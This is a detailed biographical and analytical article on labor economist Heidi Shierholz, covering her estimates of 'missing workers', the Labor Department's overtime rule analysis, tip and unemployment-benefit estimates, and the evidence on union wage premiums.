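# Heidi Shierholz: from labor economist to president of the Economic Policy Institute

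## Academic training and the survey evidence on unemployment, to 2014

Heidi Shierholz (born 1971) is an American labor economist and the president of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies how economic policy affects low- and middle-income workers. She earned a BA in mathematics from Grinnell College in 1994 and an MS in statistics from Iowa State University in 1996, then moved to economics at the University of Michigan, completing an MA in 2001 and a PhD in 2005. She was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto from 2005 to 2007 and an economist at EPI from 2007 to 2014. She was chief economist of the US Department of Labor from 2014 to 2017, then returned to EPI as policy director and became its fourth president in 2021.

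Jeff Faux, Lester Thurow, Ray Marshall, Barry Bluestone, Robert Reich and Robert Kuttner founded EPI in 1986. Eight labor unions, including the United Auto Workers and the United Steelworkers, initially pledged five years of funding. EPI says unions supplied about 29 percent of its funding between 2005 and 2009, and foundations about 53 percent. The institute calls itself nonpartisan, though journalists usually call it left-leaning or pro-union. Lawrence Mishel, its president from 2002 to 2017, recruited Shierholz as a labor economist in 2007.

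### Wages and work among people with little schooling

Before that move, Shierholz and Rebecca Blank, an economist at Michigan's school of public policy, had studied why American men with little schooling had lost ground in the labor market since the late 1970s while women with the same schooling had not. Their paper is the only publication listed on the University of Toronto's *Heidi Shierholz* page.

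Blank and Shierholz (2006), in *Exploring Gender Differences in Employment and Wage Trends Among Less-Skilled Workers*, studied people aged 18 to 54 from 1979 to 2004, using roughly 190,000 to 260,000 survey records for each year. They defined "less-skilled" as having a high school degree or less. In 2000 dollars, the median hourly wage fell 15 percent over the period for male high school dropouts, to $9.27, and 6 percent for male high school graduates, to $12.80. It rose from $7.08 to $7.42 for female dropouts and from $8.50 to $9.95 for female graduates. The gap between men and women narrowed, but women still earned about a fifth less than men with the same level of education.

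To find out why, the two economists estimated how schooling, work experience, family situation and other traits related to wages in 1979, and then did the same for 2003. They split the change in average log wages between the two years into two parts:

change in log wage = (change in traits × 1979 returns) + (change in returns × 2003 traits)

The first part is how wages would have changed if workers' traits had changed but the labor market had rewarded each trait as before. The second part is the change in wages due to changes in those rewards. On this measure, less-skilled women's wages rose by about 13 percent and less-skilled men's fell by about 6.5 percent. The women's measured traits had changed little, and almost all of their gain came from changes in the rewards. A year of schooling now raised their wages less than before, but experience raised them more, and marriage and children held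 them down less. For less-skilled men, the rewards for both schooling and experience fell. The wages of women with education beyond high school rose by nearly 30 percent.

Blank and Shierholz's findings are descriptive, and they acknowledged that they could not pinpoint the causes. They were particularly concerned that the makeup of the "less-skilled" group had changed. The share of women in the data with no more than a high school degree fell from 63 percent in 1979 to 42 percent in 2004, leaving a smaller and probably less advantaged group. Blank and Shierholz tried standard statistical corrections for who ends up in work, but left them out because the estimates varied so much.

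They ended by warning that as women's working lives came to resemble men's, less-skilled women might start to suffer as less-skilled men had. Later evidence gives the warning some support. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, another Washington think tank, compared employment among men and women without a college education, using data through October 2017, and concluded that the "problem with men" is not specific to men.

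The 2006 study included results on unemployment, Shierholz's next subject. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, annual earnings fell 1.1 percent for white women, 1.7 percent for Hispanic women and 2.0 percent for Black women. They fell 1.7 percent for white men, 2.9 percent for Hispanic men and 3.7 percent for Black men. The Great Recession began in December 2007, the year Shierholz joined EPI, and national unemployment reached 10 percent in the fall of 2009.

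### Why unemployment can fall when nobody finds a job

Most of the evidence in the 2006 study came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Much of Shierholz's work at EPI also relies on it. The survey counts adults as employed if they have a job and unemployed if they have none and are actively looking for one. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including retired people, students, parents at home, and people who would take a job but have given up searching.

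The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed and the unemployed together. In a town with 90 people working and 10 looking for work, the rate is 10 percent. If three of the ten stop looking, the rate drops to 7 out of 97, or 7.2 percent, even though no employer has hired anyone. Their leaving also lowers labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

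An Economic Policy Institute research assistant, writing in the institute's *Thinking Like an RA, Jobs Day Edition*, recalled "a tale of two surveys" during the recovery after 2009, when the survey of employers showed meager job growth while the household survey showed unemployment falling quickly. People leaving the labor force could account for the difference. But people leave for many reasons, and the oldest baby boomers had turned 62, the earliest age for Social Security retirement benefits, in 2008. Economists disagreed about how much of the fall in labor force participation was cyclical, meaning caused by a weak job market, and how much was structural, meaning caused by long-run trends.

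Shierholz first estimated how much of the fall in labor force participation was cyclical in *Labor force participation*, published by the Economic Policy Institute in May 2012. She took the participation trends from 1989 to 2007 for groups defined by age, sex and education, and extended them to 2011. If those trends had continued, 65.4 percent of adults would have been in the labor force in 2011. The actual figure was 64.1 percent, down from 66.0 percent in 2007. By this estimate, 1.3 points of the 1.9-point fall, about two-thirds, were cyclical. She applied the same share to the April 2012 data and estimated that there were nearly four million "missing workers", people neither working nor looking for work because job opportunities were weak.

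### The monthly estimate, step by step

In 2013 she turned the idea into a monthly series, which EPI updated when the official jobs figures came out. Her launch post, *New EPI Economic Indicator*, explains the method in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. For the baseline, she replaced her own extended trends with projections that Mitra Toossi of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published in November 2007, just before the recession. Those projections assumed a healthy labor market through 2016, so Shierholz treated them as an estimate of what participation would have been without the slump.

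1. Take the participation rate that the BLS projected for 2016 for each sex in each of six age groups, and draw a straight line from 2006 to 2016 to get the expected rate for the current month.
2. Multiply each expected rate by the number of people actually in that group, and add up the results. The total is the potential labor force.
3. Subtract the actual labor force. The remainder is the number of missing workers.
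4. Add the missing workers to both the unemployed and the labor force, and recompute the unemployment rate.

For July 2014, the third step gave 5.86 million missing workers. Among those aged 25 to 54, when few people retire or study full time, 1.85 million were men and 1.38 million were women. Another 1.05 million were under 25, and 1.58 million were 55 or older. The official unemployment rate was 6.2 percent, and including the missing workers raised it to 9.6 percent. Those two rates imply a labor force of about 156 million, with some 9.7 million unemployed, so the fourth step is (9.7 + 5.86) ÷ (156 + 5.86), or 9.6 percent.

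That last step is the least realistic, because it treats every missing worker as someone who would be searching without success. Shierholz herself had written in 2012 that they were unlikely all to be unemployed if they came back. The 9.6 percent is better read as a rough indication of scale. The monthly count also varies with the survey sample. It rose from 5.29 million in March 2014 to 6.22 million in April, and 900,000 people are unlikely to have lost hope of finding work in four weeks.

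Shierholz wanted the number of missing workers to be widely known. In the Economic Policy Institute's *New Monthly EPI Website Feature Calculates Number of Missing Workers*, she argued that policymakers who undercounted them would think the job market stronger than it was and withdraw support too early. The NC Justice Center (2014), an advocacy group, adapted the measure for North Carolina and counted a quarter of a million missing workers of prime working age there.

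### How far the number depends on the forecast

Shierholz's estimate depends on the 2007 projections, so one can accept every figure in the Current Population Survey and still reject it. In *Most of the Decline in Labor Force Participation*, published by the Economic Policy Institute in early 2014, she agreed that the ageing of the population could by itself account for more than 40 percent of the fall in participation. Young people's participation had also been drifting down since the 1980s, partly because more of them were in college. Yet she put the structural share at only about a quarter, because the projections showed people over 55, especially women, working considerably more than earlier generations did at that age, which offset much of the effect of ageing. Without that expected rise, the cyclical share would be smaller.

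She also answered the objection that many of the missing workers had retired early and would never return. More than 70 percent of the 5.8 million she then counted were under 55. This is a good answer to that objection, but it doesn't make the projections more reliable.

The BLS projections appeared optimistic. The Monthly Labor Review's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2007) gives a labor force of 151.4 million out of 228.8 million people aged 16 and over in 2006, and projects 164.2 million out of 250.6 million in 2016. Participation would therefore fall from 66.2 to 65.5 percent over a decade in which the baby boomers would begin to retire. Balakrishnan (2014), in *U.S. Labor Force*, reported for the International Monetary Fund that the rate had fallen to 62.9 percent by July 2014, the lowest since 1978.

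Economists in the Federal Reserve system thought most of that fall would have happened anyway. Aaronson, Cajner and colleagues (2014), in *Labor Force Participation*, called the 2007 BLS baseline "somewhat dubious". Several of them had published a much lower forecast in 2006, before the crisis, and it had tracked the actual decline well. They pointed out that the BLS had extended past trends for each group rather than modelling why people work, though they conceded that an experimental BLS model of that sort had given similar results. They calculated that ageing explained 1.3 points of a 2.8-point fall between late 2007 and mid-2014. The weak economy explained only about a quarter of a point in their main model, and as much as one point in their comparisons across states. Even the higher figure is about a third of the fall, while Shierholz attributed three-quarters to the weak economy.

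The White House Council of Economic Advisers reached a conclusion in between. In an analysis summarized for the research network CEPR, it attributed about half of the drop to ageing and a sixth to the ordinary business cycle. It could not determine whether the remaining third came from older trends or from the unusual depth of the recession. The analysis cites Shierholz's 2012 brief.

Others made similar arguments, and not only on the left. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2012), in a paper it revised in September 2014, held that demographic change explained less than a quarter of the fall in labor force participation, because the White House figure ignored rising levels of education. That left open how much of the rest was cyclical. A commentary from Equitable Growth (2014), a Washington research center, was closer to her argument. It held that the participation rate of people aged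 25 to 54, whom retirement hardly affects, undermined claims that the decline was mostly structural.

EPI's later revision showed how much its estimates depended on the assumption about what would have happened without a recession. In November 2014, its *Missing Workers* page still used the BLS projections and gave an adjusted unemployment rate of 9.2 percent, against an official 5.8 percent. By July 2017, EPI had dropped those projections. *Missing Workers* (2017) instead used trends that EPI had estimated for each age group and sex from the two decades before 2006, with four-fifths of the weight on the second decade. Changing only this assumption cut the count of missing workers for July 2014 from 5.86 million to 3.17 million, and the adjusted unemployment rate from 9.6 to 8.1 percent.

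Balakrishnan estimated that the total fall in participation was equivalent to 7.5 million workers. EPI's original estimate was 78 percent of that number, and its revised estimate was 42 percent. Published estimates of the cyclical share at the time ranged from 20 to 60 percent, so the revision moved EPI from above that range to near the middle of it.

### What participation did next

Participation at a given age rose as the economy improved, which should not have happened if the missing workers were gone for good. Cajner, Coglianese and Montes (2021) returned to the question in *The Long-Lived Cyclicality of the Labor Force Participation Rate*, using data through 2019. Tomaz Cajner also co-wrote the 2014 Federal Reserve paper.

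The three economists, all at the Federal Reserve Board, avoided having to guess the national trend, which had been a problem for everyone in 2014. They looked at what happened inside individual states after an unexpected fall in output, and adjusted for age. To isolate shocks that came from outside a state, they used its mix of industries and how those industries were doing nationally. After a one-point shock to output growth, unemployment peaked within about a year and recovered fully in six years. Participation fell for four years, to about 0.2 points below where it started, and took about eight years to recover.

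They then scaled this pattern up to the size of the Great Recession and compared it with the national figures. The two matched closely, with a slow decline to 2014 and then a rebound, and only a small part of the age-adjusted shortfall remained unexplained by the end of 2019. They concluded that much of the shortfall had been cyclical. It had looked permanent in 2014 partly because participation had not yet had time to start recovering.

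This is substantial support for Shierholz's view, but the 2021 study adjusts for ageing first, so its result applies only to the part of the fall that ageing does not explain. If ageing accounts for nearly half of the fall and most of the rest was cyclical, the cyclical share is near one half. That is well above what the Federal Reserve economists believed in 2014, well below the three-quarters that Shierholz published that year, and not far from EPI's revised figure.

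Cajner and colleagues also complicate Shierholz's account of who the missing workers were. The number of people outside the labor force who said in the survey that they wanted a job returned to normal along with unemployment. The long delay came from people who had gone to school or were looking after home and family, and who took years to return. They left because of the slump, as Shierholz said, but many were probably not waiting for a job, which is another reason to be careful with an unemployment rate that includes them all.

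### Books, graduates and the case for weak demand

Besides the monthly estimate, Shierholz co-wrote two editions of *The State of Working America*, the survey of wages, jobs and living standards that EPI had published since 1988: the 2008/2009 edition with Mishel and Jared Bernstein, and the twelfth, in 2012, with Mishel, Josh Bivens and Elise Gould. She also wrote a yearly report on the job market for new high school and college graduates. The Women's Media Center lists the 2013 report as *The Class of 2013: Young graduates still face dim job prospects*. That year she also co-wrote a paper on technology and wages. When she left for the Labor Department in August 2014, *EPI's Heidi Shierholz Named Chief Economist at the U.S. Department of Labor*, published by the institute, credited her with creating the missing-worker index.

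In most of this work, Shierholz held that unemployment stayed high after 2008 because demand was weak, not because the jobless lacked skills. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Retraining helps if employers have openings and cannot find qualified people, and government spending then does little. But when employers have too few customers, retraining only changes who gets the scarce jobs. In her 2012 brief, she called for expansionary policies to create demand, and cautioned that success might raise the unemployment rate for a while as missing workers began to search again.

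Her own numbers loosely fit that diagnosis. In July 2014, participation was below expected levels for men and women in every age group she reported, which looks more like a general lack of jobs than a mismatch in a few trades. Age and sex are poor stand-ins for skill, however, so the 2021 Federal Reserve study, which separates people by education, offers better evidence. It found that less-educated workers aged 25 to 54 left the labor force in large numbers after a shock, while participation among the more educated did not change significantly. If missing skills had been the main thing keeping people out, it is hard to see why participation should have recovered as the job market did.

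Demand alone explains the longer record less well. Aaronson and colleagues noted that participation among less-educated men of prime working age had been falling since well before the recession. Blank and Shierholz had found a similar decline in 2006. The share of less-skilled men who worked at least 1,000 hours a year fell by 6.5 percentage points between 1979 and 2003, even though that period included two long expansions.

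## Estimating the effects of labor rules, 2014–2021

In August 2014 Shierholz became chief economist of the Department of Labor under Secretary Thomas Perez. At EPI she had mostly measured what was already happening to workers, but part of her new job was to help estimate how a rule would affect them before it took effect.

Taylor explains in *Bringing Economics into Policy Discussions* that the department wanted an economist present because most political appointees knew how to move a bill through Congress, but few knew much economics. As a result, their discussions tended to skip what a policy would displace and how anyone would carry it out. Under the Department of Labor's *Delegation of Authorities and Assignment of Responsibilities* (2009), the chief economist ran an office inside the policy division. By January 2017, the department's *Leadership Team* page listed Shierholz in the Office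 of the Secretary, with Perez and his chief of staff.

Her critics objected to her background at EPI. *Obama Appoints Soros-Backed Wonk to Labor Department*, a hostile report in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, said that EPI's board included leaders of ten major unions and that EPI received more than $5 million in union money between 2011 and 2013. It quoted Michael Saltsman of the Employment Policies Institute, a group that opposes minimum wage increases, who called EPI "Big Labor's research wing" and expected her studies in government to mirror its ideology. Her union ties predated her job at EPI; according to National Journal, she had worked at the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, and at the Bureau of Labor Statistics before her doctorate.

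Mishel defended the choice in the Economic Policy Institute's announcement. "EPI's loss is America's gain," he said, adding that Shierholz understood that the American worker should be "front and center of economic policymaking". Josh Bivens, EPI's research and policy director, praised her gift for putting economics into plain English. Neither man answered Saltsman, and Mishel came close to agreeing that she would bring a point of view. The department's analysis of the overtime rule is a better test, because it is detailed enough to check whether the numbers were skewed toward that view.

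### How the department estimated the overtime rule

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay time and a half for hours beyond 40 a week. Nearly all hourly workers have this right. Salaried executives, administrators and professionals do not if their actual duties fit those categories and their pay reaches the overtime salary threshold. Most salaried workers who earn less than the threshold must get overtime pay, whatever their job title. The threshold had been $455 a week, or $23,660 a year, since 2004, so an assistant manager earning $25,000 a year could work 60 hours a week for the same pay as 40.

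President Obama told the Department of Labor in March 2014 to update its overtime rules. The department published a proposal in July 2015 and received more than 270,000 comments, according to its *Final Rule to Update the Regulations Defining and Delimiting the Exemption* (2016). The final text, the department's *Defining and Delimiting the Exemptions* (2016), doubled the salary threshold to $913 a week, or $47,476 a year, from December 1, 2016, and provided for automatic increases every three years. Forty percent of full-time salaried workers in the South, the lowest-paid region, earned less than the new threshold.

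An agency that issues a major rule must publish an economic analysis of it. For the overtime rule, the department had to work out which workers it covered, how employers would respond, how much money would move from employers to workers, and what compliance would cost.

The Labor Department first used the Current Population Survey to estimate that 4.2 million exempt workers would become eligible for overtime unless their employers acted to keep them exempt. Nearly all of them earned between $455 and $913 a week. Another 5.7 million white-collar workers in that range were already eligible because of their duties and would now qualify based on salary alone.

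Employers' responses were much harder to predict. A worker who earns $500 for a 50-hour week makes $10 an hour. If the employer keeps the hourly rate and the hours the same, the overtime premium raises weekly pay to $550. But the employer could also cut the rate to $9.09, so that 40 hours at that rate plus ten at time and a half still come to $500.

Critics of the rule expected the second outcome. The Heritage Foundation's *Salaried Overtime Requirements* argued that employers largely cut base pay, leaving total hours and earnings about the same. The Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of Overtime Pay Regulations* argued that competition for workers already kept pay at the right level and that the department had not shown a systemic problem of overwork and underpayment.

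The department took a middle position. It reasoned that employers who cut the hourly rate all the way would run into the minimum wage, damage morale, or have to explain why two people in the same job earned different rates. Two earlier studies, from 1991 and 2010, suggested that rates fell only partway. For the worker in the example, the department's method gives a new rate of about $9.40 and weekly pay of $517. The department then assumed that a 10 percent rise in the hourly cost of labor would reduce hours by 2 percent, which shortens this worker's week by about 20 minutes and lowers pay to about $513.

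Some employers would find it cheaper to raise a salary to $913 and keep the worker exempt. The department gave the example of a worker who earns $900 for a 70-hour week. With overtime, even at a reduced rate, that worker would cost about $1,006, so a $13 raise would be cheaper. The department sorted all 4.2 million workers this way into four groups.

| Newly covered workers | Number | Expected effect |
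|---|---|---|
| Never work overtime | 2.56 million | No change in pay |
| Sometimes work overtime | 817,000 | Overtime pay, with a lower base rate for about half of them |
| Regularly work overtime, and overtime is the cheaper option | 759,000 | Overtime pay on a lower base rate, and slightly shorter hours |
| Regularly work overtime, and a raise is the cheaper option | 96,000 | A raise to the threshold and no overtime |

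Workers would gain $1.29 billion in the first year, or about $300 per person covered (about $770 per person who ever worked overtime). Employers would also spend $678 million that year on reading the rule, adjusting payrolls and tracking hours, though these costs would average $295 million a year over ten years. The department estimated that all this would come to less than 0.03 percent of payroll.

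Public discussion often used numbers larger than the 4.2 million people at the center of the department's analysis, six in ten of whom would not have earned more. The Congressional Research Service's *Overtime Provisions in the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA)* cited a departmental estimate of 13.1 million people affected. The Economic Policy Institute's *Restored overtime protections will benefit 12.5 million working people* included 7.6 million who already had the right to overtime and would find it easier to prove.

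Shierholz did not write the rule. Obama had ordered it five months before her appointment, and the department's Wage and Hour Division issued it. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI President Heidi Shierholz welcomes Department of Labor final rule* credits her with working closely on the economic impact analysis, and a biography from the Hamilton Project, an economic policy program at the Brookings Institution, says she fought for the regulation. She had publicly supported it in *Increasing the Overtime Salary Threshold Is Family-Friendly Policy*, a paper the Economic Policy Institute published on August 20, 2014.

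Still, the department's analysis doesn't look like an advocate's work. The department counted 4.2 million newly eligible workers, while EPI counted 4.9 million. It assumed that employers would offset part of the gain by lowering pay rates. It also warned that it might be overestimating salaried workers' gains because the two main studies it relied on also covered hourly workers.

### What happened to the threshold, and to pay

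On November 22, 2016, nine days before the rule was to take effect, a federal judge blocked it. He held that the department could not make such a large increase without the approval of Congress. Many employers had already made their plans. OnLabor's *The New Rule* cites a survey in which 56 percent of employers still intended to comply, and Fortune (2016) reported a poll in which most small businesses were keeping the pay changes they had made.

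Payroll records support this. Quach (2025), in *Wage Hysteresis and Entitlement Effects*, found that employers raised some workers' salaries to exactly $913 even after the injunction kept the rule from taking effect. The raises lasted, and employers did not offset them with slower raises or lower starting pay over the next 18 months. Employment at the most exposed firms did not change.

The Trump administration replaced the blocked rule with a weaker one in 2019. The American Action Forum's *Understanding the New Overtime Rule* puts the new threshold at $684 a week and reports the Labor Department's estimate that 1.3 million workers would become eligible. The Biden administration tried again in 2024. The Economic Policy Institute's *Explaining the Department of Labor’s new overtime rule* (2024) lists the planned thresholds as $844 a week that July and $1,128 a week, or $58,656 a year, in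 January 2025. Shierholz, by then the institute's president, said she was thrilled. She cited projections that 4.3 million workers would gain protection and that wages would rise by $1.5 billion a year, or about $350 per worker.

A federal court in Texas struck that rule down in November 2024. The threshold was still $684 in June 2026, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (Quach, 2026).

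Some states, however, set higher salary thresholds than the federal one, and these give the best evidence on what the federal rules would have done. Quach studied 19 increases in six states between 2014 and 2021, using payroll data that cover more than a tenth of the US labor force. He compared pay and employment in those states with pay and employment in states that did not change their thresholds. In the month of an increase, the number of salaried jobs paying between the old and new thresholds fell by 21 percent. For three-quarters of these jobs, employers had raised the salary to just above the new threshold. They converted about half of the rest to hourly jobs, and the remaining loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

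Average earnings among the targeted workers rose by 1.4 percent, mostly through higher base pay. About 16 percent of them got this raise, worth roughly 8.5 percent of salary, and most of the others got nothing. The department's figure of $300 a year is a little under 1 percent of pay for someone midway between $455 and $913 a week, so it was roughly right, though perhaps low.

The department had wrongly expected employers to raise the salaries of only 2.3 percent of affected workers to the threshold. It thought others who worked long weeks would get overtime pay instead, often on a reduced base rate. The two percentages have different bases, since the department counted only workers who passed the duties test, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Quach found no sign that employers cut base pay, which also counts against the Heritage Foundation's prediction. Employers evidently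 dislike tracking and limiting managers' hours enough to pay a good deal to avoid it.

The department had declined to estimate whether employers would also have to raise pay for people just above the threshold, saying that it had no data. Quach found no effect outside the targeted range of pay, which supported that decision. The department also believed that the rule would create some jobs as employers spread hours among more people, which was the original purpose of overtime law in 1938. Quach found no such increase, as opponents who expected little from work-sharing had argued.

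Hours did not fall either, which matters for Shierholz's side of the argument because EPI had argued that the 2024 rule would give workers either their time back or more pay. According to the state evidence, a minority got more pay and hardly anyone got time back. Trade associations had made the opposite mistake. In one survey that the department reviewed, 70 percent of human resources managers expected to restrict overtime.

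None of this could have been known in 2016. Survey data can show in advance how many people earn between two salaries, and a model can show how much the answer depends on each assumption, but finding out which assumption was right required payroll records from places that had raised the threshold.

### The tips employers could have kept

Shierholz returned to EPI in 2017 as policy director. She led its Perkins Project on Worker Rights and Wages, a team that tracked the Trump administration's labor policy. In this role, she estimated the effects of rules she opposed.

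In December 2017 the department proposed to let employers who paid the full minimum wage take control of their workers' tips. ThinkProgress' *Trump administration’s proposed labor rule would rob tipped workers of $5.8 billion* reported that the department justified this partly as fairer to cooks and dishwashers, who could then share the tips. But the proposal did not require employers to pass the money on. A week later Shierholz and three EPI colleagues, David Cooper, Julia Wolfe and Ben Zipperer, estimated how much employers would keep.

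The Economic Policy Institute report first estimates total tips. Full-service restaurants took in $280.2 billion in 2016, so a tip rate of 10 percent gives $28 billion in tips. Adding reported tips from outside food service brings the total to $36.4 billion. Employers would first have to raise everyone's wage to the minimum, which would leave about $26 billion that they could take.

The estimate depends mostly on the last step, in which the four economists used survey data to predict what each tipped worker could earn in a job without tips, given age, education, state and similar traits. They assumed that employers would take everything above that amount, since a worker with no better offer would stay, but would take nothing from union members. They then lowered the figure for states whose own laws or courts protected tips. The result was $5.8 billion a year, or 16 percent of all tips. They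 had first estimated $6.1 billion, but revised it after noticing that they had overlooked protective laws in Washington and Montana, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Employers would pocket $5.8 billion in workers’ tips under Trump administration rule* explains.

Their estimates ranged from $523 million, if employers took tips only at the rate at which they already underpay the minimum wage, to $13.2 billion, if they took every dollar the law would allow. The range is so wide that $5.8 billion is just one reasonable guess at the amount workers would lose, though the loss would be large.

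The tip estimate may well be too high. It assumes that non-union employers will cut pay as far as they can, whereas the 2016 overtime analysis assumed that concerns about morale and fairness hold them back. Both assumptions are defensible, but each makes the case for protecting workers look stronger. Quach later found that employers avoid cutting pay, which suggests that the overtime assumption is closer to the truth.

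The department had published no estimate, although agencies must quantify costs and benefits where they usefully can. Shierholz suggested that any good-faith estimate would have shown a large shift of tips to employers, and that the administration wanted to hide it. In February 2018, Amsterdam News (2018) carried reports that the department had concealed evidence that workers could lose billions. The reports support her suspicion about the omission, but they are little help in judging whether $5.8 billion was the right number.

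In March 2018 Congress amended the Fair Labor Standards Act to bar employers, managers and supervisors from keeping workers' tips. The amendment allowed kitchen staff to share in tips where everyone earns the full minimum wage. The Economic Policy Institute continued to estimate the cost of tip rules. Its *Workers will lose more than $700 million annually under proposed DOL rule* concerned a plan to let employers give tipped workers more untipped work at the lower tipped wage.

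### Jobs and the $600 unemployment benefit

When the pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. State benefits averaged $334 a week, according to The Century Foundation, so many people received more than they had earned at work. Shierholz argued for an extension, saying in Cleveland Scene that the money was paying for food and rent and that ending it would worsen racial inequality.

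The same article gave an EPI estimate that more than 5 million jobs were at stake. The estimate was Bivens's work (Common Dreams, 2020). In EPI's *Cutting off the $600 boost to unemployment benefits*, he measured how much the supplement had added to personal income in May 2020 and scaled that to forecasts of unemployment over the following year, which gave about $509 billion. He assumed that each dollar would generate $1.50 of economic activity as people spent it and others earned it. The total activity equaled 3.7 percent of GDP, which he converted into 5.1 million jobs.

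The economist Jason Furman, whose approach Bivens adapted, had projected just under 3 million jobs at the peak. Much of the gap arises because Bivens used actual income data for May, while Furman used official projections. The method also treats job losses as strictly proportional to the size of the benefit cut. When Senate Republicans proposed a supplement of $200, the Economic Policy Institute's *Cutting UI benefits by $400 per week will significantly harm U.S. families* (2020) put the loss at 3.4 million jobs, two-thirds of the first figure. But the first $200 probably matters more to a family without wages than the last $200.

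Congress let the supplement lapse and later revived it at $300. Employment kept rising in between, but this doesn't refute Bivens, who estimated how many more jobs there would have been with the supplement.

The main argument against the $600 supplement was that it paid people to stay at home. An EPI post, republished by Common Dreams as *Joblessness Remains at Historic Levels* (2020), called this concern "massively overblown". It noted that 7.5 million people had gone back to work in May and June while the supplement was in place, and that about 70 percent of the likely recipients among them had been getting more in benefits than they had earned in their old jobs. There were also 14 million more unemployed people than job openings. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth added that benefits let people weigh the danger of infection before taking a job.

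The shortage of openings is the strongest of these points, and it is the same argument about weak demand that Shierholz made after 2008. The 7.5 million figure is weaker evidence because businesses were reopening and calling their staff back, and it cannot show how many more people would have returned if benefits had been smaller.

Answering that requires comparing people whose benefits rose by different amounts. Peter Ganong, Fiona Greig and colleagues did this with bank account records in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024). They found that the supplements had a large effect on spending and a small one on how quickly people found work. Bivens's estimate relied on spending. The small effect on job-finding supports EPI's view that the worry was exaggerated, but not the headline of the July post, which claimed that there was no evidence of a disincentive.

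## Leading EPI and arguing for worker power since 2021

Thea Lee, who came to EPI from the AFL-CIO to succeed Mishel, left in May 2021 to run international labor affairs at Biden's Labor Department. Shierholz became president that September, as Gruenberg reported in *Shierholz takes over at Economic Policy Institute*. In EPI's announcement, she said "deliberate policy choices" had caused inequality, slow wage growth and the widening gap between Black and white workers' pay, and promised to use the institute's research to win reforms.

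EPI has grown under Shierholz, from $7.9 million in spending in 2020 to $13.6 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Economic Policy Institute*. Its income varies from year to year, probably because foundations often commit several years' money at once. It was $16.5 million in 2021, $8.1 million in 2022, $16.2 million in 2023 and $11.9 million in 2024. Shierholz earned $239,242 in 2024. On Think Tanks' *Economic Policy Institute* puts the staff at 59 in 2025.

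### What unions do for pay

Shierholz told HuffPost, in *Economic Policy Institute Names Economist Heidi Shierholz Its Next President*, that EPI still had work to do to discredit the idea that people are paid what they are "worth". In the simplest textbook account of the labor market, employers compete for workers until each person's pay matches what that person adds to output. Shierholz thinks pay also depends on bargaining power, the ability of workers, alone or in unions, to win better terms from employers. Laws that make it harder to organize or quit weaken that power and hold pay down.

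Shierholz made the case for unions in July 2021, two months before her promotion, in *Testimony prepared for the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions* (Shierholz, 2021). She reported that the share of workers under a union contract fell from 27.0 percent in 1979 to 12.1 percent in 2020. She cited Mishel's estimate that the median worker would have earned $1.56 more an hour in 2017 without that decline, or about $3,250 a year for full-time work. Mishel also attributed a third of the growth in inequality between middle and high earners to the decline.

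Shierholz argued that unions also raise pay at nonunion firms, which have to match union standards to keep their staff and avoid an organizing drive. The US Treasury's *Labor Unions and the Middle Class* (2023) describes the same spillover.

Shierholz blamed the decline of unions on employers rather than on workers losing interest. The share of nonunion workers who said they would vote for a union rose from a third in the late 1970s to nearly half in the late 2010s. Employers face charges of illegal conduct in more than 40 percent of union elections, though a charge does not prove a violation, and they pay no punitive damages when they break the law. The survey results are good evidence that demand for unions did not collapse, but they don't show how much of the decline came from employers' resistance and how much from the loss of jobs in heavily unionized industries such as manufacturing.

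Her remedy was the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would stiffen penalties and make organizing easier. The House had passed it that year. In the hearing record, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *The Right to Organize* (2023), Senator Mike Braun of Indiana objected that the bill would burden small firms before they grew large enough to need a union. The bill went no further. When union coverage fell to 11.6 percent in 2021, Shierholz called the decline a "wakeup call to lawmakers", Common Dreams (2022) reported.

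She also told the senators that unions narrow the pay gap between Black and white workers, because Black workers are more likely to belong to one and gain more when they do. The Economic Policy Institute quotes her saying that Hispanic workers also gain more. Congressional Democrats put the gain at 17.3 percent for Black workers and 23.1 percent for Latino workers, against 10.2 percent overall, in a report announced in the House Education and Labor Committee's *Ed and Labor Committee, Joint Economic Committee Release New Report*. The Center for Economic and Policy Research found a smaller gain for Black workers, 13.2 percent, in *The Union Advantage for Black Workers*.

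### How economists estimate the union advantage

Senator Patty Murray, who chaired the 2021 hearing, said that nonunion workers earned 84 cents for every dollar union workers earned. By that measure, union workers earned 19 percent more, nearly twice the 10.2 percent advantage that Shierholz gave. Murray compared all union workers with all nonunion workers, while Shierholz compared those with similar education, experience and occupation in the same sector.

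Economists usually make the second comparison with an equation of this kind:

log wage = a + b × (union contract) + c × (education, experience, occupation, sector) + unexplained part

The union term is 1 for workers under a union contract and 0 for everyone else, so *b* measures the pay difference between union and nonunion workers who match on the other traits. A value of 0.097 means the union workers earn 10.2 percent more. If the average union worker earns $25 an hour and the average nonunion worker $21, a nonunion worker with the same recorded traits as the union worker would earn about $22.70. Traits would then account for $1.70 of the $4 gap and the union advantage for the other $2.30. The Center for Economic and Policy Research used the same general method and found an advantage of 11.3 percent among young workers in 2022.

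The equation can adjust only for what a survey records. Once a union has raised pay, more people apply, and the employer can choose the most capable and reliable applicants. They might have earned more anywhere, in which case *b* overstates the union's effect. Unions may also find it easier to organize profitable firms that would have paid well regardless. But *b* can also understate the effect, because union pay scales tend to limit what the best performers earn, so some of them may prefer nonunion jobs. Spillovers also shrink the measured gap by raising nonunion pay.

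Following the same people as they move between union and nonunion jobs removes the effect of fixed traits such as ability, but people often change jobs for reasons that also affect their pay. The 10.2 percent figure is therefore a sound measure of the pay gap between similar workers, but weaker evidence of how much a particular worker would gain if their workplace unionized.

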